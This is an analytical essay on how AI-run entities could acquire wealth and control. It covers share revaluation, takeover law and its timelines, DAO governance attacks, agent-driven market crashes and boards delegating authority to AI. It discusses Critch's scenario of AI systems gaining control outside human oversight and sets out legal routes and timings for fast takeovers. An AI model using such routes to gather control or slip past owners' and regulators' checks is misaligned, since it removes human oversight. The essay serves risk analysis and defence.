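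The formula holds the gap constant, which becomes less plausible as the entities' share rises if output is fixed. If total wealth does not grow, humans lose whatever the entities gain. With a gap of 100 points and a share of 0.1%, humans lose only about 0.1% of their wealth a year. The share stays below 10% for the first 4.7 of the 7 years, so the transfer is nearly invisible for most of that time. By the time the share reaches half, humans are losing wealth at a rate of 50% a year, which is very hard to miss. If revaluation makes total wealth grow quickly, human wealth can keep rising in dollars while its share falls, and people may mind much less.

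Managing more money lowers traders' returns, as the Medallion fund shows, but it seems to help patient investors. Trammell and Patel cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, because they could hire better managers and had access to more kinds of investment. But Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with a given budget will eventually get the same quality of AI advice. If so, a human investor and an AI-run fund of equal size would end up earning about the same.

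### Revaluation

The price of a company depends on what investors expect it to earn. The usual way to calculate it is present value, which adds up the expected profits of all future years and counts later ones for less:

V = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + C₃/(1+r)³ + …

Here C₁ is next year's profit, C₂ is the following year's, and so on. The discount rate r is the yearly return investors demand for waiting and for bearing risk.

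Investors expect a hypothetical robot manufacturer to earn $1 billion every year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth $10 billion. It then announces a better design and a new factory, and investors come to believe that it will earn $5 billion a year from the sixth year on. The extra $4 billion a year would be worth $40 billion at the end of year five, which is $24.8 billion today. The company is now worth about $34.8 billion, although it has not built any additional robots and is not expected to for five years.

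The manufacturer can nevertheless buy more. Suppose it has a billion shares and wants to buy a $10 billion mining company by issuing new shares to that company's owners. Before the announcement, its shares were worth $10 each, so it would have had to issue another billion, giving those owners half of the combined company. After the announcement, it would need to issue only about 287 million, giving them 22%.

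This can happen as fast as people change their minds, but factors outside the company also limit it. If investors expect a boom everywhere, they may demand a higher return, because people who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save. At a discount rate of 15%, the manufacturer would be worth $20 billion instead of $35 billion, even with the same prospects. Trammell and Patel mention that share prices could fall after automation while dividends rise.

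Tokens are more volatile still. A token that entitles its holder to part of a DAO's fees has a present value, as a share does. If a token pays its holder nothing, every C in the formula is zero, and its price depends on how many people need it to pay for something and on what buyers think the next buyer will pay for it.

When shares rise in value, the gain goes to whoever holds them. If humans own the robot manufacturer, they have become $24.8 billion richer. Its management, human or AI, has instead gained the ability to pay for things by issuing shares. An AI-run entity would become wealthy in its own right only through shares or tokens that no human ultimately owns, such as those in the treasury of a DAO without human members.

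### AOL and Time Warner

On 10 January 2000, near the top of the internet boom, the online service America Online (AOL) announced that it would buy Time Warner, the owner of Warner Bros., HBO, CNN, *Time* magazine and a large cable network, and pay in shares. According to *That's AOL folks…* (Johnson, 2000), AOL had only recently begun to make a profit, yet investors valued it at twice as much as Time Warner. The balance sheets in Time Warner's *Form 8-K* (2000), a filing with the American securities regulator, show that little of that value came from things AOL had already built or bought.

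| | AOL | Time Warner |
|---|---|---|
| Market value before the announcement | More than $163 billion | $83 billion |
| Total assets at the end of 1999 | $10.3 billion | $51.2 billion |
| Property, plant and equipment | $0.9 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Expected part of the combined profit | About 30% | About 70% |
| Shareholders' part of the new company | 55% | 45% |

AOL earned $271 million in the first quarter of 2000, excluding one-off gains, according to *America Online Posts Record Earnings* (2000). At that rate, investors were paying about 150 times the company's annual profit. At a discount rate of 10%, a company whose profit never grows is worth ten times its annual profit, so nearly all of AOL's price depended on profit growth that investors expected but had not yet seen.

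The deal worked the same way as the robot manufacturer's. Each Time Warner share was exchanged for one and a half shares of the new company, AOL Time Warner. That took about 1.9 billion new shares, which Time Warner valued at $67.75 each. Preferred shares, options and $300 million in fees brought the estimated cost to about $146 billion. Without paying any cash, AOL's shareholders acquired more than half of a media company whose buildings and equipment were worth ten times those of AOL.

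AOL paid a takeover premium for Time Warner, which is the amount above the market price that a buyer must offer to get the owners to sell. Its offer valued Time Warner's shares at nearly $165 billion, about double their market value, according to Johnson. Time Warner's share price rose by a third on the day the deal was announced. An AI-run entity buying many companies would also have to pay premiums, and each deal it announced would lead the owners of the next target to ask for more.

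However, a buyer with overpriced shares can afford a large premium. Suppose Time Warner was really worth its $83 billion. AOL's old shareholders came out ahead if their 55% of the combined company was worth more than all of AOL on its own, which is true if AOL's real value was below about $101 billion. For that, investors would have had to overvalue AOL by at least $62 billion, and it seems they did.

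The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny built a general theory on this idea. Chicago Booth's *A Phenomenon of the Market* explains that managers of overvalued companies know their share price will not last, so they use their shares to buy more sensibly priced "hard assets". Telling investors this would lower the share price, so the managers talk about the benefits of combining the two firms instead. Some sellers accept because they want to cash out soon. A manager near retirement, for example, may find it much easier to sell the buyer's shares than their own company's.

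Shareholders of companies bought with stock tend to end up worse off if they do not sell around the time the merger is completed, according to *Direct Evidence on the Market-Driven Acquisitions Theory*, a statistical study of such mergers. Time Warner's shareholders are an extreme case. At the end of January 2001, after the deal had closed, Wagner (2001), in *AOL Beats Street Estimates*, described it as a $106 billion merger and reported that the two companies' combined revenue had grown by 11% in 2000. The original announcement had promised a company worth $350 billion, but AOL Time Warner's *Form 10-K405* (2002) valued the shares held by outside investors at about $102 billion in February 2002. The company reported a loss of $98.7 billion for 2002, a corporate record, and the stake of Ted Turner, its largest individual shareholder, had fallen from about $8 billion to about $2 billion. AOL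 "used its highly inflated stock to purchase hard assets," an analyst told CNN/Money (2003). Sloan (2011), in *Want to see real currency swings?*, calculated that Time Warner's owners received AOL stock with a stated value of about $110 for each share they gave up, and that this stock was worth $28.71 eleven years later.

The cable network, the film studios and the magazines were still there throughout. Almost all of the loss was in the price of claims.

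The American securities regulator, the SEC (2005), charged that the company had also inflated the revenue that supported its price. From mid-2000 to 2002, according to the SEC, it used round-trip deals, in which it gave other firms the money to buy advertising from it that they would not otherwise have bought, and then recorded the sales as revenue. The company paid a $300 million penalty without admitting or denying the charges, and agreed to remove about $500 million of advertising revenue from its past results, on top of $190 million it had already removed. AI-run entities that trade mostly with one another, as Alexander's steel company and robot company do, could easily produce revenue of this sort, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish it from real growth.

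AOL's managers gained control by using overpriced shares, but they were out by 2003, as Sloan recounts, because the new company's shareholders and directors could still remove them. Their removal did not give Time Warner's shareholders their old company back.

### AI valuations in 2025 and 2026

Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, seven companies at the centre of the AI boom have more than tripled in value, while the rest of the American stock market has risen by about half, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). The seven companies' combined value has therefore at least doubled relative to the rest of the market.

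Furman then used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres and buying computers for them had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending was around $840 billion a year, but Furman assumes that 75% of the increase went on imports, which do not add to US GDP. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders spend more, raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

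So the claims tripled while output rose by less than one per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because GDP is one year's output and a share price covers all the years to come. Furman's estimate also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, but those seem small so far. Furman calls the signs of them "debatable and not large", and Federal Reserve staff think the recent rise in productivity mostly has older causes (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). The valuations may turn out to be right, but most of the value is in things that do not exist yet, and shareholders can already spend it.

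In March 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI bought the social network X entirely with shares. Musk announced that the deal valued xAI, which was two years old, at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. He controlled both companies, so xAI did not have to persuade an independent seller that its shares were worth the price, as AOL had to when it agreed to buy Time Warner with shares in 2000.

Highly valued companies also spend on construction. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. Investors can price the buildout's data centres today, but the last of them will not be ready for years.

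Investors can also withdraw the purchasing power they provide. The seven largest American technology companies together lost about $800 billion of market value on 23 July 2026, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That is more than five times the price paid for Time Warner. If all the AI gains on the stock market disappear and the data centre boom ends, Furman's model predicts about half a percentage point less growth in the following year and no recession.

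Of the four sources, revaluation is the only one that has already moved hundreds of billions of dollars of purchasing power in days. The companies that benefited have human shareholders and chief executives. An AI-run entity could use the same route only if investors believed that it would make profits and share them. A DAO with no identifiable owner might find it harder to convince them that it would share profits than a listed company with a board would. An entity could hardly become rich this way in secret, because a great many people would have to value it highly.

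### What the seller receives

A purchase by an AI-run entity does not in itself make humans poorer. If a woman sells a factory worth $100 million to an AI-run fund for $100 million in cash, nobody's wealth changes, but the fund now decides what the factory makes.

If she accepts shares in the fund instead, more can go wrong. Suppose the fund is worth $300 million before the deal and issues her $100 million of new shares. She then owns a quarter of a fund worth $400 million.

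| Event | Seller's wealth | Wealth of the fund's earlier owners | Who directs the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | $100 million | $300 million | The seller |
| After the sale | $100 million | $300 million | The fund |
| Dilution: the fund then doubles its shares and gives the new ones to its earlier owners | $50 million | $350 million | The fund |
| Devaluation: the fund's original business proves to be worth only $100 million | $50 million | $150 million | The fund |
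| Refusal: the fund moves its assets to another company and stops paying her | Nothing, unless a court helps | $400 million | The other company |

Each of the last three rows starts from the position just after the sale. The devaluation is a smaller version of AOL's case. The earlier owners lose half of their wealth when the truth comes out, but they still have $50 million more than the $100 million they would have had without the factory. That $50 million equals the seller's loss.

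She could protect herself by selling her shares at once, as the research on mergers would suggest, but someone else would then hold them when the price falls. If the buyer is human, she avoids the loss but humans as a group lose just as much. If the fund's earlier owners are human shareholders, wealth has moved from one human to others, and the AI system has gained only control of the factory. The human share of wealth falls only to the extent that the gains go to entities no human owns.

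A voluntary sale transfers control first, and wealth may follow later. Humans who sold everything they owned to AI-run entities would still be as rich as before, as long as banks honoured deposits and courts enforced shareholders' rights. But they would hold financial claims instead of the things they sold, so their wealth would depend on what those claims were worth and whether others would honour them.

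### Whether today's owners would keep their share

Trammell and Patel think that people who own capital when full automation arrives could keep it almost indefinitely. They argue that until now, capital and labour have each depended on the other to be productive. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each additional one earns less and workers' wages rise. This has kept capital owners from taking an ever larger share of all income. Once robots can do every job, more capital no longer requires more workers, and this limit disappears. Income then goes to capital, and owners who reinvest most of it get further ahead. Without a heavy tax on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to those of their heirs who save most and take the right amount of risk.

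In the past, new fortunes have interrupted this process because founders of successful companies kept large stakes. But in the essay's scenario, the entrepreneurs are AI systems, which are capital that humans own and leave to their children. On this view, AI-run entities would make a few human families immensely rich but acquire no wealth of their own.

A commenter on the essay objects that the AI systems will probably end up owning the capital themselves, and cites an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge compares humans who hope to live off their investments with Europe's landed aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system, and industry needed capital for canals, railways and factories. Yet within one or two centuries they were minor players at best, even in many countries that had no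 revolution. Millidge gives several reasons, the first three of which are about wealth.

During the Industrial Revolution, factories came to earn far more than land, which had been the main source of income for centuries, so people who started with one small factory overtook people with large estates. After a transition to AI, the most productive form of capital might change again, to computing power, the AI systems themselves, or something nobody owns today because it does not exist yet.

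Index funds, the natural choice for anyone who wants to own a bit of everything, cover companies that are already large and listed. In a period of rapid change, most growth comes from new firms, and even a professional investor cannot buy into every start-up in Silicon Valley. The best of these firms often need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the shares.

The third reason is leakage, the value that owners fail to capture from those who use their capital. To keep the whole of a growing economy, owners would have to charge each user exactly what the capital is worth to that user. Landlords came close to this with tenant farmers, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. But industrialists knew much better than any landlord what a factory on a given site might earn, so they could pay the market rent and keep the difference. AI systems that understand their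 businesses better than their human investors do would also keep some of the value, and would reinvest it. If only 1% of the value leaks to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds, and faster growth makes each round shorter.

One reply is that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, but that average covers only those still recognisable as nobility. The French and Ottoman royal houses lost their thrones, and the nobles of eighteenth-century Poland were a far larger share of the population than titled landowners are today. The reply still has some force for living standards, and Millidge accepts that humans might become much wealthier in absolute terms while their share shrinks towards zero.

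The more serious reply is that human investors lose their disadvantage if people can align AI systems with their owners' interests and aligned systems are as capable as any others. Their position would be like that of aristocrats who entered the Industrial Revolution with loyal industrialists and engineers, in proportion to their wealth, who worked only to enrich them. Factories would still have replaced land, but the aristocrats would have owned the factories. In the wealth-share formula, a would equal h, and the human share would not change. This reply depends on how well alignment works, and alignment is what went wrong in Critch's story.

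The disagreement between Millidge and the two essayists is therefore largely about whether an AI system can keep what it earns. Trammell and Patel treat AI systems as property, as present law does. Millidge assumes that independent AI systems will have their own money. Today they could hold it in a crypto wallet, or informally in a company whose owners don't look closely. Leakage on Millidge's scale would require these arrangements to become common.

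The two accounts disagree about billionaires, but for most people they differ less than it seems. Trammell and Patel point out that the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and that an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, and in 2023 the richest 1% of households held 54% of all publicly traded shares. Under either account, a family with a house in Kansas City would be in the position of a minor landowner in 1800.

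Both processes are slow. Trammell and Patel describe one that takes generations of inheritance. Millidge expects the decline of human ownership to take many decades or even centuries, because new energy supplies, computing capacity and infrastructure take time to build. An AI-run entity that wanted to direct a large part of the economy within a year or two would have to buy with highly valued shares, or direct property that humans still owned, instead of waiting for its returns to compound.

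## How fast claims change hands and how slowly production follows

An AI-run entity that has the money can buy a share in less than a second and control of a listed company in about two weeks at best. A new power station takes years because it has to be built first.

| Transaction or project | Duration | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a share trade on an exchange | Less than a thousandth of a second | Computing speed and the length of the cables |
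| Signing a supply contract between two software agents | Seconds to minutes | How long the agents bargain, and what they may sign without asking a person |
| Transferring a token on the Ethereum blockchain | About 12 seconds to enter the record, about 13 minutes to become final | How often the network's computers agree on new entries |
| Settling a share sale in the United States | One business day | A regulation, and the working hours of banks |
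| Buying control of a listed US company whose board agrees | 16 days after signing | Minimum periods in securities and antitrust law |
| The same purchase if the board refuses | Four weeks at the very least, often one or two years | The board's defences and the dates of shareholder meetings |
| An in-depth merger review | About nine months | Officials who request documents and read them |
| Building a data centre | Four months inside an existing building, otherwise one to three years | Electricity supply, equipment and construction |
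| Building a gas-fired power station | Two to three years, plus the wait for a turbine | Turbine makers' order books, permits and the grid connection |
| Building a chip factory | Three to four years | Specialised machines, and months of adjustment before enough chips work |
| Building a nuclear power station | About ten years | Safety approval and very exacting construction |

An exchange's computers fix the price of a trade when they match a buyer with a seller, but the buyer becomes the owner only at settlement, when the shares and the money move. In the United States, settlement has taken place one business day after the trade since May 2024. The delay greatly reduces the cash brokers need, because they can offset purchases against sales. A broker that buys 1,000 shares in the morning and sells 900 at the same price in the afternoon has to pay for only 100. On a blockchain, trade and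 settlement can be a single step, but the buyer then needs the full price in hand for every trade.

Software agents can already bind the companies that use them to contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly all American states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. A supply contract can therefore be in place as soon as the programs agree, unless one of the companies requires a manager's approval. Faster contracting does not by itself speed up delivery. If a smelter has already sold this year's copper, faster negotiation can only change which customer gets it.

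Building times vary a good deal. In 2024, xAI fitted out its first data centre in Memphis in 122 days, but it started with an empty appliance factory and brought in mobile gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. At the Vogtle nuclear power station in Georgia, builders poured the first concrete for the third reactor in March 2013, and the reactor entered commercial operation in July 2023.

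AI could shorten parts of construction. Better planning would reduce the time crews spend waiting for one another, and robots can work at night. But the longest waits are often for products from other companies. The few companies that make large gas turbines, for example, have orders for years ahead. An AI-run entity could pay another customer for an earlier place in the queue and get its power station sooner, but the other customer's power station would then be delayed.

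### Buying control of a listed company

Suppose an AI-run fund with one compliant human director wants to control a listed American homebuilder worth $5 billion, with 100 million shares priced at $50 each.

The fund might start by quietly buying shares on the market. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company and wants to influence it must disclose this publicly. The SEC (2023) cut the deadline for doing so from ten days to five business days. The investor then has two business days to report any significant change. The disclosures must be machine-readable, so other traders' algorithms can react to them at once.

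Antitrust law stops the fund earlier. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires buyers to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) before any acquisition above a threshold, about $134 million in 2026, and then to wait. That amount would buy less than 3% of the homebuilder. People who buy shares purely as an investment are exempt, but the fund isn't because it wants control. The waiting period also applies to purchases on the open market, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), and starts when the buyer files. The fund must also tell the homebuilder, so the board learns of the plan before the fund owns 3%.

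A tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shares from all of a company's shareholders at a stated price, is faster. The usual antitrust waiting period is 30 days, but for a cash tender offer it is 15, according to FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Under the U.S. Code (2017), the waiting period for a tender offer starts when the buyer files, so a reluctant company cannot delay it by withholding its own paperwork.

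Shareholders also need time to decide, so a tender offer normally has to stay open for at least 20 business days. On 16 April 2026, the staff of the SEC (2026) cut this to 10 for offers that meet several conditions, including that the target company's board negotiated the deal and that the buyer offers a fixed cash price for all the shares. If a rival bidder appears, the minimum returns to 20 business days.

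With the board's agreement and no public holidays, the shortest lawful path looks like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, day 0 | The fund and the board sign the agreement. The fund notifies the antitrust agencies and announces its cash offer by 10 a.m. |
| Tuesday, day 1 | The board files its formal response to the offer by 5:30 p.m. |
| Friday, day 11 | The tenth business day of the offer ends |
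| Tuesday, day 15 | The antitrust waiting period ends just before midnight |
| Wednesday, day 16 | The fund pays for the shares, holds a majority and can begin to replace the directors |

The agencies can end the waiting period early, which would bring the purchase down to less than two weeks.

This calendar starts when the agreement is signed. The negotiations before that usually take weeks or months. AI systems could prepare the documents in an afternoon, but directors have a legal duty to inform themselves before they sell a company. In 1985, the Delaware Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable because they had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. A board that accepted an AI-run fund's offer within minutes would run a similar risk.

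The agencies can also pause the waiting period by demanding more documents, a step called a Second Request. They did this in 41 cases in fiscal year 2025, or 2.1% of the deals they could have investigated in this way. The reviews that ended in the first half of 2026 took an average of 9.1 months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026). After seven out of eight of these reviews, the companies could still go ahead with the deal.

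### When the board refuses

A hostile tender offer, one the board opposes, has to stay open for 20 business days, or four weeks. The antitrust waiting period fits within that time, but four weeks also gives the board ample time to defend itself.

The strongest defence is the poison pill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hostile M&A Activity Could Spur Comeback of Takeover Defenses*. Once an unwanted buyer's stake reaches a set limit, often 15%, all other shareholders can buy new shares at a steep discount. If the fund buys 15 million of the homebuilder's shares, each of the other 85 million shares might entitle its holder to buy one new share at half price. If they all do, the total rises to 185 million shares. The fund's stake falls from 15% to about 8%, and the shares it bought for $750 million are worth about $578 million. Buyers therefore almost always stop below the limit and negotiate.

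A board can adopt a poison pill very quickly because it does not need a shareholder vote (Haynes Boone, *The Best Offense Is a Good Defense*). After the broadcaster E.W. Scripps received an unsolicited bid, its board adopted a pill that took effect immediately and was to last a year (RTTNews, *E.W. Scripps Board Adopts Shareholder Rights Plan After Acquisition Bid*). A buyer that thinks a million times faster than the directors gains little from its speed, since the directors only have to meet once.

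Delaware law also delays mergers at many listed companies. The Delaware Code's *Business combinations with interested stockholders* (2022) bars a large shareholder from merging with the company for three years, unless the board approved beforehand or the shareholder reached 85% of the votes in the same transaction that made it a large shareholder. An AI-run fund could still own a majority of the homebuilder and appoint its directors throughout those three years, as long as it did not merge the homebuilder into itself or move large parts of the homebuilder's assets elsewhere.

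To remove a poison pill against the board's will, the fund has to get other directors elected, which may mean waiting for the next annual meeting. If only a third of the seats come up for election each year, the fund needs two meetings to win a majority.

### The real estate purchases in Critch's story

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the wealthy DAO buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies between months 6 and 12. The legal minimum of 16 days per purchase would allow this, since eleven purchases would fit into six months even one after another, and a buyer can make several offers at once. Buying landlords might take even less time, because the antitrust notification rules exempt purchases of office and residential buildings and of companies that own little else. The DAO might have to wait only for the tender offers.

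The exemption may not last. President Trump has ordered the agencies to review large investors' purchases of single-family homes, and in March 2026 the agencies asked the public whether the notification rules should change as a result. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) also describes a Senate bill that would treat all of a buyer's residential purchases in a calendar year as a single acquisition, so a buyer could not avoid notification just by keeping each purchase below the threshold.

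The DAO would miss its six-month deadline if boards resisted or if officials opened in-depth reviews, which last longer than six months on average. A single buyer acquiring many competing companies would be an obvious candidate for such a review. However, officials can read only so many documents. In fiscal year 2021, the number of deals reported to the agencies more than doubled, from 1,637 to 3,520, while the share that received an in-depth review fell from 3.0% to 1.9%. If AI-run buyers filed thousands of notifications in a month, the 15 days would pass for all of them, whether or not officials had looked at them closely.

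Building the free houses within the six months would be much harder than completing the purchases. In Critch's scenario, the DAO hires about 100,000 carpenters, almost a tenth of the world's total, but at the ordinary pace of American homebuilding they would not finish their first houses in that time.

### Control by token vote

In many DAOs, whoever holds most of the voting tokens controls the treasury. Buyers usually don't disclose when their stake reaches 5%, and in practice they make no antitrust filing. There is also usually no board to adopt a poison pill. If the code carries out a vote immediately, buying control can take a few seconds.

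In April 2022, an attacker used borrowed money to take control of Beanstalk, an Ethereum project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar. People who had deposited money in Beanstalk could vote on changes to its programs. The attacker used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within one blockchain transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the network cancels the whole transaction, so the lender needs no collateral. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion this way, which gave them more than two-thirds of the votes for the length of that transaction. In that time, they approved a proposal to pay out the project's funds, which had been public for a day, and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $180 million.

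A delay between the vote and its execution prevents this attack. The attacker had to repay the loan within the same transaction and did so with the money released by the vote. With a two-day delay, that money would have arrived too late. A borrower might still find a way to return the tokens and wait for the payout, but the other members would have two days to cancel the decision or withdraw their deposits.

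Another protection is to count only the tokens that members held before the proposal appeared. Delaware company law has a similar rule. A company fixes a record date between 10 and 60 days before a shareholder meeting, and only people who own shares on that date can vote, even if someone else buys half the company the next morning. DAOs that copied these delays gave up some speed to gain time to notice an attack. Even a two-day delay, which is short for human members, gives an AI system plenty of time to check every proposal for them.

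### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Shares have begun to move onto blockchains. In mid-2025, the brokers Robinhood and Kraken started selling customers outside the United States tokens that track the prices of American shares. Most of these tokens carry no voting rights, so they can't be used to take over a company. In December 2025, the SEC's staff allowed the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the central record of most American shares, to test tokens that carry the same rights as the shares.

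Trading hours are growing too. The Nasdaq exchange announced in March 2025 that it planned to offer trading around the clock on weekdays from the second half of 2026. The New York Stock Exchange followed in January 2026 with plans for a separate platform where tokenised shares would trade at all hours, including weekends, and settle immediately.

Software agents can now make payments. In May 2025, the crypto company Coinbase introduced a system that lets a website charge an agent directly and receive payment in digital dollars within seconds. In Google's version, announced that September, users sign a digital mandate that sets out what their agent may buy. With such tools, a traveller who once compared flights in several browser tabs can give an agent a destination and a budget and have it book the flight, as *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes. Agents also trade shares,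 and by September 2026 Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents do the trading.

These changes affect the fastest rows of the table. Tokenised shares in the homebuilder would settle in seconds instead of a day, but the company's buyer would still have to wait 15 days for the antitrust agencies and hold the offer open for 10 business days.

Regulators are also shortening those periods. Within three years, the SEC has halved both the deadline for disclosing a 5% stake and the minimum length of an agreed cash offer. Its staff made the second change with a four-page order that cited technological progress among its reasons. In-depth merger reviews, which averaged more than 12 months for most of 2025, are getting shorter too. Governments could also shorten the building times by issuing permits faster, but they cannot halve the time it takes to make and install the machines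 in a chip factory.

### Fast prices and slow goods

The best-known case of a market moving faster than people could follow is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. A futures contract is an agreement to trade at a set price on a later date. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

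High-frequency traders, whose computers hold a position for seconds at most, bought many of these contracts and sold them to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. The disorder had already spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. By about 3 p.m., most prices were close to normal again.

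Shares in the consulting firm Accenture were among those that traded for a cent. Its staff, clients and offices were the same at 3 p.m. as they had been half an hour earlier. The crash was too brief for anyone to close a factory or cancel an order in response, and nobody gained control of a company through it.

AI agents could make such crashes deeper. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, gave three language models a position in a stock and recorded their trades. All three sold everything after reading one fake headline. They did the same after reading the text of a false press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then filled a simulated market with agents that made the same decisions. When 400 of them read the fake headline, the market crashed in every run because they all sold everything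 at nearly the same time.

The second result required no attacker. In a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010, prices fell by 9.2% without the agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks never started in the 300 main runs. Two simple controls removed both effects: a switch that freezes an agent's orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and a fixed loss limit outside the model's control. None of the 15 published trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed had such a switch in its design. The percentages are a poor forecast because a simulated market is far simpler than a real one, but the mechanism only requires many agents to react in the same way to the same news.

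A crash that lasts, unlike one that is over in half an hour, can affect the physical economy by changing people's plans. After the financial crisis of 2008, lenders withdrew credit and builders started far fewer houses for years. Price changes can stop construction much faster than they can start it, since a bank can cancel a loan in a day.

### Virtual agent economies

How far a crisis among AI agents spreads depends on their connections with everyone else. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how permeable their boundary is, meaning how much events inside affect the human economy and vice versa.

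Markets for AI agents vary in permeability, meaning how freely they connect to the human economy. A sealed test market where agents trade play money is safe, but agents can't buy anything real with that money. At full permeability, agents trade in the same markets and currencies as people. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect something close to full permeability to emerge unplanned if nobody acts. No single company can prevent this, because permeability depends on everyone's choices together, and a firm that keeps its agents inside a sealed market loses business to firms that do not.

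A separate currency for agents could provide some insulation if people supervised its exchange for ordinary money. Critch's GasCoin is a separate currency, but it lacks that supervision and so provides no such insulation.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading. In their example, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One person cares most about the beach and the other about public transport, so one assistant gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its user. Both users may end up happier, but there is still only one room, however fast the assistants negotiate. Faster negotiation has much the same limit in another of their examples, in which one robot's agent pays another robot to do a nearby job first, because a robot can be in only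 one place at a time.

Fast negotiation could nevertheless change who owns things. Early studies suggest that more capable assistants get better deals, and even a tiny advantage compounds over many deals. Suppose an agent gains 0.1% each time it trades its whole budget. Its budget would grow by 10.5% after 100 deals and to 2.7 times its original size after 1,000. An agent that negotiates all day might get that far, unlike a person who negotiates a few large contracts a year, but only if it keeps finding partners who accept slightly worse terms. Those partners could start using better agents or stop trading. The most exposed are people who cannot afford a good assistant but have to trade anyway, for example to rent a flat.

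### Which clocks remain

Trades in shares and tokens, token votes without a delay, and contracts that agents may sign within limits a person set beforehand already happen at machine speed. Everything up to day 150 in Critch's story belongs to this group, at least once the companies have given their own agents enough authority. Otherwise, a deal may have to wait for a human executive to answer the DAO's email.

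Taking control of a listed company still requires about two weeks for the legal process, and the people involved can take much longer. But a single purchase can transfer control of an enormous amount of property. When shares in a landlord company with 20,000 houses change hands, the company remains the registered owner of each house, so nobody has to record 20,000 new deeds. Buying shares is therefore a much faster way to gain control of the world's buildings than buying the buildings themselves.

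The production lag begins only after the purchase, and it delays new construction but not a decision to stop building. An AI-run fund that bought the homebuilder could order all work to stop on day 16, but it would wait months for the first house it ordered.

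## How humans can keep ownership and lose control

An AI-run fund would need about $5 billion and two weeks to take over a listed homebuilder, but the company's board could give an AI system the same power in an afternoon by letting it choose plots, set prices and sign contracts. No shares would change hands, so nobody would have to notify the antitrust agencies or make the shareholders an offer. The shareholders would still own the company, receive its dividends and elect its directors.

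The slow stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begin with management software that ends up doing even the chief executive's job at some companies, while the shareholders keep their shares.

### What owners keep when they delegate

No contract covers everything, so someone has to decide what it leaves open. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called the power to make those decisions the residual right of control, and they defined the owner as the party that holds it. A shop lease, for example, may fix the rent but not mention solar panels, and if the tenant wants to put some on the roof, the landlord decides. In one of Grossman and Hart's own examples, if an insurer owns the client list, an agent who leaves cannot take along the clients they won.

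A company that puts an AI system in charge keeps its residual rights, which are the rights to decide whatever its contracts leave open. The board can overrule any decision, rewrite the system's instructions or switch it off. But each contract the company signs leaves less for the owners to decide. If a mining company agrees to sell all its copper to one buyer for the next 20 years, it still owns the mine but can no longer choose its customers. An AI system with permission to sign contracts can therefore sign away the owners' residual rights without owning anything itself, and the contracts stay in force after the board switches the system off.

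### Why an owner approves what an informed agent proposes

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, an owner and an agent look for a project among several that seem alike from outside. Some are so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing at random. The owner learns which project is which with probability E, and the agent with probability e.

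- If the owner knows, the owner picks the project that suits the owner best and gains B.
- If only the agent knows, the agent proposes its own favourite. That project also suits the owner with probability α, so the owner can expect to gain αB.
- If neither knows, they do nothing and the owner gains nothing.

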